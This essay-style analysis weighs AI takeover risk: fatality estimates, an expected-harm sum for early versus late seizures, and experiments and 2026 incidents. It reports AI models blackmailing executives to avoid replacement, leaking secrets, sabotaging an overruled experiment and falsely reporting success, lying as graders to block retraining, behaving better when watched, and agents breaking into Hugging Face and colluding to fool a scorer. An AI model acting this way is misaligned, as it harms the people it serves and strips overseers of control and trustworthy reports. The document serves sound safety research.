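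Delegating work to machines doesn't disempower people as long as they can take it back. But a late seizure of power would more likely be permanent, because the alternatives to the AI, and the knowledge of how to run them, would already be gone.

### How many people would die

The most detailed estimate is an informal one in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people then alive, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He calls the subject very speculative. His definition of a takeover leaves out AIs that acquire power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the bargain, so the figures don't apply to an AI that stays lawful.

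He estimates that much of the danger comes after the AIs have won. AIs that expanded industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or consume the biosphere for energy, killing people as a by-product. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. For scale, a billionth of today's world output is about $110,000 a year. An AI that cared even very slightly about people might accept that loss.

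Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have such slight concern at about 85%. He sees a roughly 20% chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was extremely impatient or was racing rivals that wouldn't slow down. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care more, or that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion and expects the expansion to kill about 30% of people on average.

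Greenblatt guesses that where industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, the takeover itself would kill around 25% of people on average, through fighting and the measures AIs take to hold on to power. He expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share because they would be less sure of winning without mass killing. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from a pandemic. He thinks few AIs would want to kill people for its own sake.

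If Greenblatt is right, about a third of humanity would die after even a bloodless seizure. Gaining power lawfully could spare people the battle, but it would not protect them from what the AI builds later. Their survival would then depend on whether the AI cares about people at all, and ten years of obeying the law is little evidence either way.

Critics mostly dispute whether an AI would care about people even a little. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put the chance of this above 10–15%, reasoning that making an AI care about people for their own sake would require alignment work to go very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone by consuming the Earth for resources.

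Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He doubts that many takeovers would kill an intermediate share, such as half, because people who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This is a good objection to the idea that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity, though an average of 50% can also come from a mixture of very mild and very deadly takeovers. It also supports the idea that early resistance matters, because an AI that had already disarmed people would face much less resistance.

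Killing everyone is harder than killing most people. In a 2025 article in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND reported that a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors, since the world has too few warheads to irradiate all its farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. He and his colleagues nevertheless judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. An AI trying to kill everyone would probably have to keep searching for survivors, which a weak AI could not do in the middle of a war. An early attempt to seize power could therefore kill enormous numbers of people without causing extinction, which is more likely after an AI has fully won.

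### An illustrative sum

Suppose a successful seizure causes 100 units of harm and a failed one causes 10. Suppose also that AIs with little lawful influence attempt an early seizure in 50% of cases, and that 20% of those attempts succeed. The average attempt then causes 28 units of harm (20% of 100 plus 80% of 10), so the expected harm is 14 (50% of 28).

Now suppose the AIs accumulate influence lawfully first. Many become content or lose their posts, so only 15% attempt a seizure, but 95% of those attempts succeed. The average attempt then does harm of 95.5, and the expected harm is about 14.3. The lawful phase prevents 70% of the attempts but leaves people slightly worse off, because the chance of an AI taking over rises from 10% to about 14%.

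If a late success does harm of only 60, the total falls to about 8.6. The figure of 60 could come from splitting the original 100 into 40 for deaths and damage and 60 for the permanent loss of control, then assuming that a late success kills nobody. The table shows the two parts separately and adds a case in which dependence raises the deaths and damage from a late success to 70.

| Case | Expected deaths and damage | Expected permanent loss | Total |
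|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempts | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Late attempts, as violent as early ones | 5.8 | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Late attempts, nobody dies after a success | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Late attempts, deadlier because of dependence | 10.1 | 8.5 | 18.6 |

The third row probably understates the harm, because it assumes that the AI keeps sparing people for as long as it rules. Greenblatt estimates that a bloodless seizure would prevent only about a third of the deaths. On that estimate, the harm from a late success would be about 87, and the total would be about 12.5.

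If a successful late attempt does the original harm of 100, a lawful phase helps people only if late attempts happen in fewer than about 15% of cases. If the harm is 60, the threshold rises to about 24%. In this example, keeping humans able to defeat a late attempt would do more good than making a successful one bloodless. If humans kept enough control that only 40% of late attempts succeeded, the expected harm would be 6.9 even if every success did the full 100.

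The sum leaves out the extra years of ordinary life that a lawful phase would give people, and the extra time it would give researchers to learn how to align AI systems. But it also leaves out the chance that a failed early attempt would warn people in time, whereas nobody could act on the warning from a late attempt that succeeded. For the early case, the sum counts only the first attempt, although survivors would still have to deal with the next generation of AIs.

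### Making a transfer of power less bloody

Greenblatt argues in *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict seems leveraged* that people could try to make an AI takeover less violent as well as less likely. He hopes for a bloodless coup instead of a bloody revolution, for negotiation that makes fighting unnecessary, or for the less lethal ways of taking power to be the easier ones. He is unsure whether any of this is feasible.

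Negotiation appeals to him most, but an AI that opens talks reveals itself and may lose the advantage of striking first. He suggests that talks could be secret, or that humans could commit in advance to terms on which they would give up a large part of their control. The two sides could then settle their conflict without war. For instance, neutral judges might simulate a conflict between the freight system and the army, and the government would hand over the ports if the system won. As with drawing lots over an off-switch, this works only if the loser keeps its word. *Should AIs be encouraged to cooperate* similarly proposes making AIs more willing to negotiate peace with each other instead of destroying rivals pre-emptively. The paper puts the chance that a leading AI will want to attempt that kind of world conquest within ten years at less than 5%.

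After a bloodless coup, an AI might still kill people later. Steven Byrnes replied to Greenblatt that an AI which cared about people at a level of 0.1% would let them live only if it were also 99.9% confident that they posed no threat to everything else it valued. Humans might find a flaw in its software or build a new AI, and even prisoners sometimes escape. If killing people raised the AI's chance of keeping power by more than 0.1 percentage points, it would kill them despite caring about them a little.

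The AI could watch everybody instead of killing them, but how closely would depend heavily on its computing power. Greenblatt considered an AI that could process 10¹⁶ tokens, or fragments of text, in six months. Spread over 8 billion people, that is about five tokens, or roughly four words, per person per minute, which may be too few to catch a careful conspiracy. An AI with a thousand times as much computing power could monitor people closely, so it would have less reason to kill them. A weaker AI might still refrain from mass killing because it could need human workers for jobs its robots couldn't do, and because the killing would provoke people who might otherwise have accepted its rule.

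Making takeovers less bloody could also make them more frequent, because less damage and fewer deaths would both lower the AI's break-even chance of winning. In the example, cutting harm from 100 to 60 no longer helps people if it raises late attempts from 15% of cases to about 25%. The safest way to reduce violence is therefore through rules that also make an AI less likely to win, such as rules that keep weapons out of its reach.

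Longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live over the coming millions of years, have a different objection. Humanity might eventually use the resources of many galaxies, and a misaligned AI that took them would destroy most of their value whether or not it spared the 8 billion people alive today. Greenblatt accepts that preventing violence has no clear direct benefit on this view. In the table, a longtermist would look mainly at the permanent-loss column, where late attempts do more harm than early ones (8.5 against 6) and the amount of bloodshed makes no difference.

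On this view, a peaceful outcome can also be a disaster. Of every 100 AIs in the example, 35 would have attacked early but do not attack late. Suppose half of them acquire nearly everything by lawful means. If that does as much permanent harm as a seizure, the longtermist's total rises by 10.5, to about 19. *What failure looks like* describes a loss of this kind, in which people do get richer for a while and nobody can point to a moment when things went wrong. In that scenario, present human values are only one weak force among many by the time civilisation spreads to other stars.

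Most people, though, care a great deal about whether they and their families survive, so they would consider a peaceful transfer of power much better than a massacre. Someone can share that concern and still put more effort into preventing takeover altogether, since that protects both people alive today and the future.

The two concerns also overlap when an AI would be satisfied with modest resources. Greenblatt thinks contracts with AIs could be quite good even for the long run if the AIs benefit less and less from extra resources. The satiable AI in the earlier examples could take 50% of the world's resources instead of 90%, leaving another 40% to humans, and lose less than 1% of its satisfaction. A negotiated settlement with such an AI could save lives and a large share of the future, but to make the same concession, a linear AI would have to give up nearly half of what it wanted.

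## What AI systems do when lawful and unlawful routes are both open

Nobody can yet study an AI that has held lawful influence for ten years, but researchers can give current models similar choices on a smaller scale. If the optimists are right, a model that can reach its goal by permitted means should use them, even when a forbidden method would gain it slightly more. If people close off the permitted means, the model gains little by staying lawful. Optimists and pessimists both expect some models to do harm in that case, so the harm is only weak evidence for either view. An experiment can test for a treacherous turn only if it runs over many rounds and leaves the model something worth taking at the end.

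### Closing the permitted routes

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for an AI agent harming its own employer to protect itself or serve a goal. The researchers had 16 models from several developers manage email at a fictional company, with permission to send messages unsupervised. In most versions the model had a stated goal, such as serving American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive would replace the model later that day, or both.

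Other emails gave the model a harmful way to respond. In the blackmail scenario, they revealed that the executive was having an affair, and in another, a rival firm asked for confidential military blueprints. Anthropic wrote the blackmail scenario to suggest that honest methods would fail. Colleagues had already argued with the executive, and nobody could reach the rest of the board. The table gives results for seven of the models, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

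| Model | Blackmail: faces replacement, and its goal conflicts with the company's | Blackmail: faces replacement by a model with the same goals | Leak: its position is safe, but its goal conflicts with the company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
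| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the leak scenario, the emails guaranteed that nobody would shut the model down or restrict it. GPT-4.1 still leaked the blueprints in 99 of 100 runs, although it never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid replacement. The guarantee removed the threat to the model, but it didn't make the lawful outcome any better for the goal the model had been told to pursue. A freight system with a lifetime contract would be in the same position if the investors could still sell the network. This is fairly strong evidence that a secure position won't restrain an AI by itself, but much weaker evidence against Barnett's proposal, because the models had no property to spend on their goal and nobody to bargain with.

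Several models defended themselves when their goals didn't seem to require it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 86% of runs in which the emails promised that its successor would have similar goals, although Bostrom had suggested that an AI might accept termination under that condition. Sometimes the models doubted the promise, and sometimes they treated their own survival as important. Giving models a right not to be replaced might remove this motive, but companies would then have to keep every old model running.

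The goal also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Direct orders not to exploit personal affairs or disclose secrets helped less. They cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75% when it faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement. In a more contrived scenario, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Seven of the ten models tested did so in more than half of their runs, so many of them lacked a reliable inhibition against killing.

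When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, ended in a leak. Anthropic also observed that models generally preferred ethical methods when those could work. Both findings are only weak support for the optimists' claim, which is about an AI that has both a reason to misbehave and a good lawful alternative, because the control runs removed the reason.

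### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Some developers' later models do much better on the same scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent rerun with 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in at most 1% of runs in every condition tested, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, leaked in 97% and let the executive die in 86%, and DeepSeek V3.2 let him die in all 100 runs.

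The good results are hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test. Anthropic examined this problem in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test about 65% of the time and real about 21%. It used blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real.

Suspicion of a test probably doesn't fully explain the newer results. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recognised every run as a test and then behaved like Opus 4, it would have blackmailed in six or seven runs out of 100. The chance of seeing no blackmail would be about one in 800. Either its training changed how it behaves, or it was so certain of being tested that it behaved better than Opus 4 did. Only the first explanation would support the optimists' view.

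Some models also behave better when they think someone is watching. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in about 95% when told that nobody would. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in 65% of monitored runs and 87% of unmonitored ones. An AI planning a treacherous turn would have to do the same. But mentioning a compliance team may also work as a hint to behave well, so this is weak evidence for the pessimists.

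Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for failures in 14 models from six developers, using new scenarios (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one scenario, the model had worked for two months on an AI company's research project and had become its unofficial technical lead. It had objected twice to a planned experiment, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, for example by making sure the experiment had no effect and then reporting success. Most other models also interfered in some runs, up to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, but almost always told the team.

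Here a model used a trusted position against the people who had given it that position, after lawful objection had failed. The result moderately supports the pessimists. The two months of good work existed only in the documents the model read, so it hadn't behaved well in order to gain the position. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test. Unlike Opus 4, it didn't behave noticeably better in those runs.

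Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to offering a lawful and an unlawful route at once. A model graded transcripts in which another AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The grader had to say only whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told the grader that developers would use transcripts with that answer to train future models not to refuse such requests. Several Claude models lied to prevent this. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a wrong answer would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong answers fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

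The researchers then let the grader decline to answer. Wrong answers fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, from 74.4% to 16.7% for Opus 4.8, and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models mostly stopped lying once they were allowed to avoid giving an answer they objected to. This is moderately good evidence for the optimists, and more direct than anything in the 2025 study. But some lying continued, and if a few AIs in every hundred still chose the forbidden route when a takeover was possible, the optimists would need something else to stop them.

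### Games in which betrayal pays

In Vending-Bench, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, ended with about $8,000 on average. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and organised price-fixing in a version with competitors.

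The model cheated in small ways throughout the simulated year rather than waiting to commit one large theft. This is evidence against the idea that commerce by itself teaches an AI to respect the law, but it is weak evidence because the instruction more or less invited cheating and the simulation had no police.

AI models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six in repeated group games in which each player could contribute up to 20 tokens. With no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Qwen also made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok also cooperated little, but it rarely lied about its contributions. If future AIs vary this much, a peaceful settlement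 would have to restrain models like Qwen as well as models like Claude.

Salib and Goldstein's case for trade depends on AIs caring about future dealings, and there is some evidence that models do. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had models play a repeated trust game and varied the chance that it would continue after each round, which made the expected length range from about 3 to 20 rounds. Most models were close to their most cooperative when the expected length was about 13 rounds. Beyond that, a longer expected game made some models more cooperative and others less.

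A long shared history can also make cooperation harder. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that some models cooperated most when they could remember five rounds or fewer, and less as their memory grew, apparently because old betrayals made trust slower to recover. Other models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated at every memory length in several of the games. An AI that remembered every broken promise might therefore be harder to bargain with after ten years than after one, even if it had never planned to attack.

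Longer games should expose any tendency of models to turn on their partners late. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave models a collaborative task in which helping others had no cost, and extended it from 10 rounds to 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro's group completed about 77 tasks in the short version and 262 in the long one, so it cooperated at about the same rate throughout. OpenAI's o3 completed only about 15 tasks in the short version but 80 in the long one, apparently because its agents had time to sort out early confusion. Neither model showed a late collapse in cooperation. This is very weak evidence for the optimists' view, because the players had nothing to gain from a betrayal.

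In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then write their moves in secret, so a well-timed betrayal can win the game. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that it had trained to be largely honest with its allies and that ranked in the top 10% of people who played more than one game in an online league. Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. Cicero shows that an AI can exploit an ally's trust, but it was a specialised system playing a game of conquest, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a general-purpose model would do in charge of a company.

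The closest match to a treacherous turn comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini led rival states and announced each move before acting. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini 50%. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, and at least once this consistency helped it build trust. Once the conflict became nuclear, Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Gemini was unpredictable at every level, so its opponents never learned when to believe it.

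Claude's conduct fits the pessimists' description well, because its reliability when stakes were low could make its later signals more misleading. But a leader in a nuclear crisis has ordinary reasons to bluff, and Claude didn't spend the early turns building strength. The simulation is good evidence that current models can deceive this way, but weak evidence that they would choose to outside a war game.

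### The incidents of 2026

Some recent incidents involved real people and organisations. In one that Lynch and colleagues mention, an autonomous AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. As in Anthropic's scenarios, the agent turned to coercion after the permitted route failed.

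In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

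The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. They had already found a way to cheat, but they believed the automatic scorer would detect it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences.

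Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had acted against people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

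AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, left the internet open and given them no specific instruction against deceiving people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Those runs resemble the blackmail experiments. But AISI adds that in some runs the agent took a forbidden route even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, which the optimists would not expect. There were few such cases, and AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

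### Patience or impulse

Neither incident looks like the work of an AI that had been waiting for an opportunity. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' attempts to get past security checks were "fairly myopic", aimed at whatever blocked their next step. The agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts to test a way of fooling the scorer, and they seldom showed interest in deceiving humans. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, and none seems to have spent weeks earning OpenAI's trust first.

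However, the agents had no reason to be patient. Each would lose its opportunity within days, when it submitted an answer or used up its budget and stopped running. Under the waiting rule, an AI in that position should act at once even if its chance of success is poor, and so should a model that expects to be replaced the same day. Impulsive behaviour under these conditions is therefore very weak evidence of how an AI would act if it expected to keep its post for years.

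Some of the July agents showed a trait that patience would require, giving up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from their failure. When the agent that started the message board was running out of budget, it passed its research to another agent with the same task. Redwood Research doubted that most early AIs could count on a successor in the way that the fictional CoCo-Q did. The July agents did work for their successors, which modestly supports the pessimists, though they did so over only a few days and towards a goal that the test had given them all.

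No agent reported the attack to a human, which is surprising for a plot of this size. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would have been less than one in a thousand. A few considered reporting it but thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, so an obvious reporting channel might have changed the result.

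Barnett doubts that copies of an AI would automatically take each other's side, but in these incidents they mostly did. This is the strongest evidence the incidents provide for the pessimists, because it weakens the hope that AIs will police one another. Copies can also coordinate very well. *When Agents Lie* (2026) put groups of copies of a single model through six games, including the weakest-link game, in which the lowest contribution usually limits what everyone earns. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5 points every time, while groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. Different models, or AIs with property of their own to protect, might still inform on each other.

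Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed than this account of impulsive agents might suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she accepts that the agents weren't trying hard to "play the long game", but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators. She judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating AI systems did six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about another six months, frontier agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

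Her forecast depends on agents becoming more capable and adopting longer-term goals. Their abilities are improving quickly, as most researchers would agree, but the incident offers less evidence that their goals are changing. An agent that wants to pass one test has little use for a company it has secretly taken over, unless it also cares about later tests or other agents. Some of the July agents did care about other agents, so her worry has some basis.

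### Whether current models want more resources

AIs that eventually stop wanting more would be easier to keep lawful, so it would help to know whether current models would. Asking them is easy but unreliable, because a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger language models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources.

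The July agents' behaviour provides some evidence. Of the 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining shared computing infrastructure or the credentials to use it, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Collecting access before knowing what it is for is a fairly pure form of instrumental convergence. At least one agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but it went on using access it shouldn't have had.

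These results don't show whether the agents would have stopped seeking resources once they had enough. The agents sought access to pass a test, and an agent that passed would have stopped running, so none had to decide what to do with resources it no longer needed. The vending-machine simulation doesn't show this either, because its instructions tell the model to get as much money as possible. To find out whether a model would stop on its own, researchers would have to give it more than its task required and see whether it still broke rules to get more.

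### What the experiments leave out

No AI system is yet known to hold lasting lawful assets. AI agents run shops and manage email, but their companies own the money and can end the arrangement at any time. Nobody has yet directly tested the optimists' central claim, which is about AIs that own property and can expect to keep it. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence against the pessimists' central claim, because that claim is about AIs that could take over the world, and no current system plausibly could.

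Longer experiments could narrow the gap. Researchers might let an agent run a small business with real money for a year, let it spend part of the profit as it chose, and occasionally give it a believable chance to take everything. If it stole early, that would suggest impulse. If it became more honest as the balance grew and then took a large sum, that would suggest patience. If it never stole, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have suspected a trap or considered the sum too small to justify the risk.

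Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose funds for paying cooperative AIs, which would produce some of the same evidence. Once a foundation held money for a model, researchers could see what the model asked to buy, whether it would share any of the money with other AIs, and at what point it stopped asking for more.
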